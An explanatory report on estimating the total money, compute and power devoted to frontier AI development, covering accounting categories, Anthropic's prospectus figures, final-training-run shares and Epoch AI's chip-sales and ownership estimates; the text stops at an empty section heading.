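# Measuring the Total Resources Devoted to Frontier AI Development, Including Off-Budget Spending

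## What is being measured, and why no single account shows it

Frontier AI development is the research, experiments, data work and training that produce the most capable general-purpose AI models. It requires highly paid researchers, a great deal of electricity and specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the hundred thousand. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), five American developers probably had the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates such quantities from public evidence, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from its work.

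Nobody publishes a total for the money and computing power that go into frontier AI development, because different organizations record different parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so their accounts show large cloud bills and few chips. The cloud companies' accounts include those chips, but combine them with the chips that serve other customers. Chip makers such as Nvidia report their sales, but, as Epoch AI points out, the immediate buyer can be a firm that assembles servers and never runs a model. State support may pass through an investment fund or a state-owned firm, and smugglers do not report their sales.

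### What development consumes

Most of the money goes to staff and compute (computing capacity or its use). *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated the full cost of developing selected models, including experiments. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Much of the staff cost was company shares. Excluding them lowers the staff portion to 19–33%, so the proportions depend on an accounting choice. The figures are also old for this industry, and compute budgets have grown several times over since. The breakdown does not list data separately, and part of the cost of data is counted as compute, since developers now generate synthetic training data by running models they already have.

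Inference means running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Serving customers this way is separate from development, though the same chips can do both. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for inference. The remaining $2.9 billion, which Epoch could not break down further, went to staff and everything else.

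Whether computing counts as development or serving depends on its purpose, not the type of calculation. A developer that runs a model to produce training data, or to let it practise tasks during reinforcement learning, is doing inference for development. R&D compute includes this inference, along with experiments and models that never reach the public. The final training run, which produces the released version of a model, is a small part of that total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI's final runs made up roughly a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024.

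### Four units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The FLOP total of a training run measures how much calculation went into a model, regardless of who owned the chips or what they cost. Developers often don't disclose the total, in which case Epoch AI reconstructs it from the type of chip, the number format and the utilisation, which is the fraction of a chip's top speed achieved in practice. Even the type of chip can be known only from unconfirmed reports. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has reportedly trained on Huawei chips but has not disclosed them in its model documentation.

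Turning FLOP into money takes two more assumptions. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $22 million on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, assuming 25% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour. Each chip would perform about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, so the run would need about 11 million chip-hours. But Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% in ordinary pre-training and hourly prices of $1.50 to $3.00, which means the same run could cost anywhere from $12 million to $56 million. Experiments add further uncertainty, since failed jobs and waiting time leave chips idle, and a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training.

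An H100-equivalent measures how much computing a collection of chips could do, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (a low-precision number format common in AI) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit allows different kinds of chips to be added together, but it doesn't measure whether the chips are switched on. It also leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which matter a good deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

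Electric power, in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts), is a useful measure because a data centre's power supply is hard to hide. But a figure in megawatts may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment or the entire site. Epoch AI calculates that at peak operation a facility draws about 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips, after including the rest of each server (a factor of 1.53), the networking (1.14) and the cooling and electrical losses (1.4). A 100-megawatt site therefore holds about 41 megawatts of chips. Power figures also understate growth in computing power when chips improve. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled during 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled over the same year, though Epoch derives this estimate largely from the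 power capacity figures, with assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using.

Dollars are the only unit in which a researcher's salary and a rack of chips can be added together, but they are a poor guide to physical quantity because prices change over time and differ between buyers. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a developer whose compute budget rose by the same proportion might have gained no compute. Dollar comparisons between countries are even less reliable. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares a hardware bill of just over $5.6 billion for an American data centre with one of nearly $4.2 billion for a Chinese data centre, but the two sums buy different machines in different numbers.

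### Stocks, flows and promises

Chips in place are a stock, measured on a given date, while chip purchases and cloud bills are flows, measured over a period. The size of the stock depends on whether it includes all chips sold or only those operating. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also expresses this flow as close to $40 billion "on an annualized basis", which is what Anthropic would spend in a year at that rate, not an amount it has already spent.

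Money flows also come in several kinds. Capital expenditure buys assets that last for years, running costs cover operating them, and a commitment is a contract to pay later.

Suppose a company builds a one-gigawatt data centre within a single year. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The company's capital expenditure is $38 billion in the first year and nothing in the second, although the chips are used only from the second year on. To compare one year with another, an analyst spreads the purchase over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI does this by multiplying the price of servers and networking by 0.24 and that of the building by 0.13, factors that combine expected lifespan with the cost of capital. With operating costs added, the centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. That figure depends heavily on a guess about how soon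 the chips will be obsolete. A three-year life for the computing equipment raises it to about $13 billion, and a seven-year life lowers it to $7 billion.

Suppose the owner now rents the whole centre to a developer for five years at $10 billion a year (an invented rent). On the day of signing, the developer has committed $50 billion but spent nothing. There are now five correct figures for the same building: $38 billion, $0.9 billion, $8.5 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion. Adding the owner's $38 billion to the developer's $50 billion would count the same chips twice.

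Published figures mix these categories. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the year's expected AI capital expenditure by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, at nearly $700 billion. It adds that some of this is for future capacity, such as data centre leases and power contracts, so that part does not fund model training this year.

### Who pays, who owns, who uses

Most of the confusion about any chip or dollar goes away once we know who pays for it, who owns it, and who uses it. A firm that trains models on its own hardware does all three. Among the specialised AI developers, only xAI came close to this before SpaceX acquired it.

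The companies that own, rent and use a data centre can all be different. Microsoft obtains some of its capacity from neoclouds, which are smaller and newer cloud companies that concentrate on AI, and rents it out to its own customers. If an AI developer trains a model on a rack of chips supplied this way, the neocloud owns the rack, Microsoft rents it, and the developer uses it. The neocloud records the rack as an asset, Microsoft records both a cost and revenue, and the developer records a research expense. Because the developer pays Microsoft, Microsoft pays the neocloud, and the neocloud may have borrowed to buy the chips, an analyst has to specify which payment is meant.

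Ownership can be just as layered, because outside investors often hold part of a data centre through a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity created to own and finance one project. Meta's Hyperion site will be jointly owned in this way. Epoch AI informally treats the company that controls the chips as their owner, and advises against using its figures for financial analysis.

A large block of compute can count toward different developers' totals depending on whether it is counted by owner or by user. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 counts toward xAI's total under the first method and Anthropic's under the second.

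Use is also disputed, though it looks like the most factual of the three questions. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on machines that Microsoft runs, and OpenAI receives a share of the revenue but has no operational control. Epoch AI estimates that counting those machines as OpenAI's might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, with an upper bound of 50%. A measure of development should fairly clearly exclude them because they serve customers, but it is not at all clear whether a measure of OpenAI's commercial reach should.

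### Off-budget, off-balance-sheet, off-ledger

Two of these terms are ordinary technical categories, and large sums in both are on public record, though people use the terms as if they were degrees of secrecy.

"Off-budget" is a public finance term with a narrow meaning in US federal usage. *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, applies it to accounts that a law excludes from the budget totals. In 2005 these were the two Social Security trust funds and the Postal Service. The budget documents routinely report the off-budget amounts and add them back to get a government-wide total. An older edition, GAO's *Budget Glossary*, separates off-budget accounts from "non-budgetary" activities, which do not belong in the budget.

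A wider sense of "off-budget" is more useful for AI. It covers public money spent through funds, state firms or subsidies that the government's main published budget does not show. Economists have long studied such arrangements. Radev and Allen (2010) discuss why they exist, how to classify them and what problems they create in *Extrabudgetary Funds*, a technical note for the International Monetary Fund. Chinese guidance funds, which are state-sponsored and pool public and other capital to buy stakes in favoured industries, are off-budget in the wider sense but not in the American one.

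In company accounting, an off-balance-sheet item is an obligation or asset that a company controls or depends on but does not record among its own debts or assets. If a developer guarantees the borrowing of a separate firm that owns its data centre, for example, the debt may appear only on the other firm's balance sheet. Such arrangements can still be disclosed. According to a FindLaw summary, rules adopted in 2003 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, required companies to describe them in a separate section and to list contractual obligations in a table. But according to *The New MD&A Rule*, a commentary from the Practising Law Institute, the definition covered only "four very technical areas", including guarantees, so a company could depend on an outside entity in some other way without having to report it in that section. The SEC amended the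 rules again in 2021, so current filings may not follow the 2003 layout.

Unlike the other terms, "off-ledger" implies concealment. It covers money or compute that appears in no account an overseer can read, or whose true owner or user the account does not state. The clearest example is chips smuggled into China in violation of American export controls, which Epoch AI estimates in a separate category that readers must switch on. A resource is not off-ledger just because outsiders lack information about it. Epoch also assigns a significant minority of the world's AI compute to unnamed "Other" owners, but many of these are presumably ordinary companies whose accounts a tax inspector could read.

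A resource can be both off-budget and off-balance-sheet and still be publicly disclosed. For example, a state fund might hold a published stake in a special purpose vehicle that rents its data centre to a developer under a published lease.

### Who wants the total

A regulator whose law applies to training runs above a certain size needs a figure for the FLOP or cost of a named developer's run that would survive a challenge in court. The regulator can't get that figure from the industry's capital expenditure.

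Rival governments care about how much computing capacity a country has accumulated and where it is located. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Even exact location data would not fully measure the capacity available to China, because a Chinese company can rent machines abroad.

Investors look at commitments and the income that has to cover them. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Investors have no reason to exclude inference, because it generates the revenue.

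People who want to slow development need to know how much compute goes to R&D, since a figure for final training runs alone would leave out most of the work. They also need to know how much compute now serves customers, because a developer under a limit could move those chips to research, or run research on chips it had declared as serving customers.

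## What developers' own accounts reveal about research spending

A company must publish its accounts before it can sell shares to the public, and several AI developers have now done so. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, listed in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its prospectus with the SEC on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

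Anthropic's filing is the best of these guides to the cost of frontier development, because the company does little except build frontier models and sell access to them. Its research and development line combines salaries with compute and includes all internal use of Claude. Analysts therefore have to isolate compute by subtraction, and the result depends on what Anthropic chose to put under each heading.

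### From the compute bill to the research share

Anthropic groups its costs both by what it bought and by what the purchase was for. Its "compute and infrastructure" total covers a type of purchase. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company's computing costs include fees to cloud providers, rent for data-centre capacity, equipment leases and energy bills. The main expense lines group costs by purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes three: cost of revenue (running Claude for paying customers), R&D (mostly compute for training and research, plus internal use) and sales and marketing (including the cut that resellers take). All three include compute, so adding the compute total to the R&D line would count most of the research compute twice.

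Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the $2.38 billion cost of revenue leaves $6.57 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most $640 million of that went to serving people who use Claude without paying, and that the remaining $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the $8.95 billion, went to training, research and internal use.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
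|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Cost of revenue | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Tom's Hardware calls the last line a minimum because it treats both of the amounts it subtracts as maximums. Some of the cost of revenue may have paid for things other than compute, and free access may have cost less than $640 million. But the $5.93 billion is a minimum for all compute that did not serve customers, including any that Anthropic's lawyers use to review contracts with Claude, so spending on development alone could be lower. The $640 million maximum for free access is also an estimate, and the article does not explain how it was calculated.

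The change over the year is more certain than either level. Anthropic's compute for research and internal use grew about fivefold, while its cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. The company therefore shifted its chips towards research and internal use, even though its revenue grew 14-fold.

None of this includes researchers' pay. Anthropic's revenue and its operating loss of $693 million imply operating costs of about $17 billion for the half-year, so compute made up slightly more than half. The profit margins that Tom's Hardware calculates imply about $3 billion more for resellers' fees and marketing. That leaves about $5 billion for everything else, including salaries and share awards, so research staff cost at most that much.

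### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving. There is also no public breakdown of the $5.93 billion into final training runs, experiments, synthetic data and ordinary office use. Anthropic names the families of chips it uses (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD) but gives no percentages or figures in gigawatts, so readers can't work out from the filing how much computing the money bought.

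The split also reflects a shortage of compute. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than it had. Since it could have sold more capacity than it did, its managers decided how much to leave for research, and they can change that amount quickly.

Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. The quarter's compute bill was larger than that of the whole first half, and just over half of it, $5.0 billion, was for compute on short-term contracts. Anthropic says in its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains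 that Anthropic bought it because customer demand had outrun its capacity. If most of the extra compute went to customers, the first-half split between research and customer use no longer held by September.

Because of the higher price, Anthropic's computing probably grew more slowly than its spending that quarter. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You traces the company's spending from $433 million in 2023 and finds it growing faster than OpenAI's, which triples each year. Both rates are in dollars, so they too may differ from growth in computing, and both cover all compute, including what serves customers.

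### Why the net loss is so large

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the same period of 2025. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, less than a fifth of the net loss.

Most of the loss came from outside the company's operations. Sacra, a private research firm, attributes $94.3 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing instruments. The operating loss was $1.26 billion, and the remaining $8.5 billion or so was also non-operating.

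A convertible note is a loan that the investor can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion on a note convertible into 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion, and the company records the $8 billion increase as a loss even though it hasn't spent any money on chips or anything else. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, this charge grew along with Anthropic's valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026.

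Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, disregards the charge, arguing that investors have in effect already converted the notes. He also observes that Anthropic has spent very little money, since it raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. That is fair as a description of investors' money but badly misleading as a measure of resources, because customers' payments covered much of the about $26 billion Anthropic spent on compute between the start of 2025 and September 2026. The net loss overstates the cost of development several times over, and the fall in cash greatly understates it.

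Even the operating result is a weak signal of research spending. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, but its third-quarter costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion while doing the same research.

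### The $900.9 billion of commitments

By 10 November Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This is the largest figure in the filing. Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. About half is due by the end of 2030, and much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045.

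Earlier totals were lower, partly because they covered different things. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters reported $518 billion in September from a confidential draft, with about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The October filing left the total blank, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion by combining firm commitments with possible spending. Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion on 2 November. Purchase commitments alone were about $314 billion, up from $55 billion at the end of 2025. That figure excludes equipment leases, including those for the chips Anthropic gets through Broadcom.

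Some of the contracts bind Anthropic much more firmly than others. Tom's Hardware collected the terms below from the October filing.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 and more from 2027 | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
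| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it; a minimum is due regardless of use |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it; a minimum is due regardless of use |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only for an unfixed serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft does not deliver |
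| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery; Nscale bills for capacity once Anthropic accepts it |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly: either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure its building in time |

Google's figure rose to $121.3 billion in the November amendment, bringing the seven contracts to about $644 billion. More than $250 billion of the $900.9 billion total therefore seems to come from agreements outside the table. The total excludes contracts with no fixed dollar amount. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts these at another $150 billion to $175 billion, including $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips and more than $20 billion for AMD's.

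The commitments are seriously limited as a measure of research spending because they reserve machines without tying them to a purpose. Anthropic can use the same rack to train a model in March and serve customers in April. The amounts due soonest are still a useful indication of scale. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill comes to about $39 billion at an annual rate, so the $70.7 billion due in the following year would be a large increase even if it signed no further commitments. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may record an expense at a different time from when the payment is due.

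### How much goes to final training runs

Anthropic's accounts don't separate the final runs that produced its released models from the rest of its research. The best evidence on the share spent on final runs comes from Denain and Wu, who compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimate that OpenAI's final runs made up 9.6% of its roughly $5 billion in R&D compute in 2024. MiniMax spent $141 million and devoted 22.6% to final runs, while Z.ai spent $216 million and devoted 12.3%.

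The Chinese companies' R&D compute figures come from their Hong Kong prospectuses, while OpenAI's is an Epoch AI estimate. The costs of the final training runs are estimates for all three companies. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the FLOP used to train each released model, mostly from Epoch's database, and converted it into dollars using assumed chip prices and utilisation. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, each time applying the same price and utilisation to every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Where a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training once.

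They also had to match spending to the right models, since a company pays for training months before it releases the result. They assumed a lag of one quarter, so they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its releases in 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025. Because the companies are growing so fast, a longer lag would change the ratios by pairing the same spending with later and probably larger models.

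MiniMax's high ratio depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost $18 million to train, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's ratio falls to 12.2%, close to the other two. But that figure is too low, because it excludes the Hailuo models' final runs while still counting the experiments behind them in the R&D total.

Z.ai's ratio probably errs the other way. Its prospectus reports what Z.ai paid outside firms for research compute but does not separate the cost of the machines it owns or leases for the same work. Including that cost would raise the total and lower the share spent on final runs. The published method is also inconsistent, because the main text gives chip utilisation in reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% of top speed, while the appendix gives 1% to 10%. Halving the assumed utilisation doubles the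 estimated training cost, so the difference matters for models that depend on reinforcement learning.

All the ratios are shares of spending. Measured in FLOP, the final runs' shares would probably be larger.

Denain and Wu looked for a pattern in the differences between companies. A developer behind the frontier can copy what has worked for others and skip much of the experimenting, so it should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Denain and Wu acknowledge that estimates for three companies, with wide error ranges, can't settle whether the pattern holds.

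The broader finding looks sturdier, because only very large errors would turn any of these shares into a majority. If Anthropic resembled the other three developers, its final runs would have accounted for between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion of the $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. This is only an illustration, because the evidence covers 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's remainder includes office use that the other totals may not include.

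### Developers inside larger companies

The subtraction works for Anthropic because everything it buys is for Claude, but it doesn't work for Google DeepMind or Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alphabet and Meta report to investors on the whole group and its main businesses, and their computing bills also cover search, advertising, social networks and, in Google's case, outside cloud customers, including Anthropic. Subtracting the cost of serving chatbot users would still leave a lot of spending unrelated to frontier models.

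Owning the hardware creates a second difference. A developer that rents pays the landlord's profit as part of its research cost, while one that owns its chips records their purchase price gradually as they wear out. The one-gigawatt data centre described earlier cost its owner about $8.5 billion a year and its tenant an assumed $10 billion. If Google did the same research in its own building as a tenant did in a rented one, Google's accounts would show a smaller sum.

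xAI presents the opposite problem, because its parent is also a landlord. Anthropic's contract to rent machines from xAI, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month, first came to light in SpaceX's filing, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by a firm with a financial position in Anthropic. At that point Anthropic's own prospectus was still confidential. Tom's Hardware reports that the rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity. In October 2026 SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits to its AI business. That business includes both the rented machines and xAI's own models. Its costs therefore include chips that Anthropic uses, and its profit reveals very little about how much xAI spends on research.

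### Paying researchers in shares

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and 1.77 billion stock options outstanding. At $74, the midpoint of its share sale's price range, the options cover shares worth about $131 billion, before subtracting what employees must pay to exercise them. This value is seven times what Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of the year.

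A developer's recorded expense for stock options can understate the cost of its staff. Under American accounting rules, a company generally estimates what an option is worth on the day it grants it and spreads that amount over the years the employee must work to earn it. If the share price later rises tenfold, the recorded expense on an ordinary option stays the same, so an option granted in 2023 may appear in the accounts at a small fraction of what its holder eventually receives.

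Which value to use depends on the question. The recorded expense is closest to the price that Anthropic and the employee agreed on at the time. A rival hiring the same researcher in 2026 would have to match the shares' current value. Someone counting cash would leave out the options, since existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. Epoch AI includes share awards in its breakdown of developers' spending. It could separate staff costs from other expenses for MiniMax and Z.ai, but not for Anthropic.

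### When a model does the research

Mint reports, citing the filing, that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Each of Claude's contributions required inference, which Anthropic counts as R&D when its own staff use the model.

That rule fits the definition of R&D compute, but the growth of such inference makes research harder to measure by looking for training. A developer could replace a large experiment with thousands of agents that write code, read results and plan the next test, and its training compute would fall while its research sped up. Anthropic expects more of this. Rijo quotes a warning in the amended prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

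The rule also causes some of one developer's research to be counted in another's serving costs. When another developer pays to have Claude write its training code, Anthropic records the compute as a cost of revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service, and Mint thinks this probably includes AI developers that train their models on Claude's answers. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that share is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. An unknown part of that money paid for frontier development, but it appears in Anthropic's accounts as ordinary sales.

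### What an audit can settle

Annual accounts in an American prospectus must be audited, so Anthropic's figures for 2025 are a rare check on outside estimates. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports operating expenses of $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went to compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on press reports, was within about 7% on compute but put all other costs at $2.9 billion, when they were $5.3 billion.

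Part of the gap probably comes from the source of Epoch's total, a projected loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. This measure leaves out the cost of equipment spread over its useful life and often, in companies' adjusted versions, share awards. An audited total removes that kind of error, but audited totals do not yet cover 2026. The nine-month statements are unaudited, and the half-year figures behind the $5.93 billion are also interim results.

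An audit does not show what a payment was for. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's costs were $34 billion and nearly half went to Microsoft. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI owed Microsoft the money, but a single invoice could cover both training models and running them for customers.

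Each company decides how to divide its computing bill between research and serving customers. For example, a cluster might cost $100 million a month, with customers using 40% of its hours, researchers using 40%, and the remaining 20% kept idle in case customer demand surges. Research would be charged $50 million if the company divided the bill in proportion to hours used, but $40 million if it treated the idle reserve as a cost of serving customers. An auditor might accept either method if the company applied it consistently, so two developers with identical clusters and usage could report different research budgets. On Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026, an accounting change of ten percentage points would move about $900 million between research and serving.

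## Counting chips and electric power when the books are closed

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs publish no accounts of their own, and Anthropic's prospectus gives dollar figures but no chip counts. Outsiders can still estimate these developers' computing capacity because chip makers report their revenue, data centres need permits and enormous cooling systems, and developers occasionally disclose how much electricity they use.

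Epoch AI publishes three linked datasets that draw on this evidence. They estimate how many AI chips the makers have sold, which companies own them, and how much capacity each developer uses. The newest, *AI Chip Users* (2026), so far covers only the five large American developers.

### How many chips exist

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, but the company rarely says how many it has shipped, so Epoch AI estimates shipments from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing products every quarter ($111.0 billion from February to October 2025, for example). Epoch subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, uses executives' remarks on earnings calls to split the rest between chip generations, and then divides each generation's revenue by an estimated average price.

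The hard part of estimating chip counts from revenue is knowing the price per chip. Published prices for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include a share of the server's cost. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had earned roughly $126 billion from its Hopper generation (the H100 and the upgraded H200) by October 2025. That would be about 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

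Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since given sales figures that can be used to check Epoch's model. In late 2025 he said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China, and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch reads the Blackwell figure as 3 million, because Huang was counting dies (the separate pieces of silicon) and each Blackwell chip contains two. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% more than Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% fewer than the adjusted figure.

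That is a decent result, though Huang's numbers aren't a fully independent test. When Epoch AI corrected a programming error that had made its chip prices too high, its estimate of Hopper shipments apparently rose above what Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back close to its original value.

Epoch AI uses other methods for other chips. Google designs its TPUs but buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch uses Broadcom's remarks about its AI revenue to estimate what Google pays, then divides by the cost of making a TPU plus Broadcom's margin to get the number of chips. For Amazon's Trainium2 it relies mainly on a figure that Amazon disclosed, and for Huawei it combines analysts' estimates. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Trainium, where known data centres set a firm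 minimum but little else is public. Epoch's *AI chip components documentation* calculates how much memory and how many silicon wafers the estimated sales would have required, and analysts can check these amounts against estimates of what suppliers produced.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of all these chips by the end of 2025, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. A delay of a few months matters this much because sales are growing so fast that recently sold chips always make up a large share of the total. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of what all chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

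There is little evidence on how long installation delays last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies partly on CoreWeave, a neocloud, which reported that installation took about three months and later in 2025 cut that to weeks. But overheating racks reportedly delayed many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems for months in early 2025, after the cloud companies had received them.

### Who owns them

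To find out who owns the chips, Epoch AI divides each maker's sales among its customers. Google's TPUs are easy to assign. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's commentary and analysts' estimates, which together suggest that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle provided around half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025. It then estimates each company's share from analysts' figures and capital expenditure.

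By this method, the same five companies owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and anything they rented abroad. The earlier figure of about 10% for China isn't directly comparable, because it comes from customs and production data and refers to where chips ended up. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who chart AI computing clusters using Epoch data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

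When companies buy different chips, their capital expenditure is a poor guide to how much computing power each one owns. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in the last quarter of 2025 bought nearly six times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on an H100 or H200, and a dollar spent on Trainium2 bought more than four times as much. Google could therefore spend less than Meta on chips and end up with more computing power. Epoch AI also leaves the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves out of its ownership data, on the grounds that both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

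Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that the error ranges for two companies' chip holdings can overlap even when one company almost certainly owns more. Suppose Nvidia sold between 8 million and 12 million chips, and one buyer took a quarter of them and another took a fifth. The buyers' ranges would be 2–3 million and 1.6–2.4 million, but the first buyer would have more chips whatever the total was.

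### Estimating a data centre from outside

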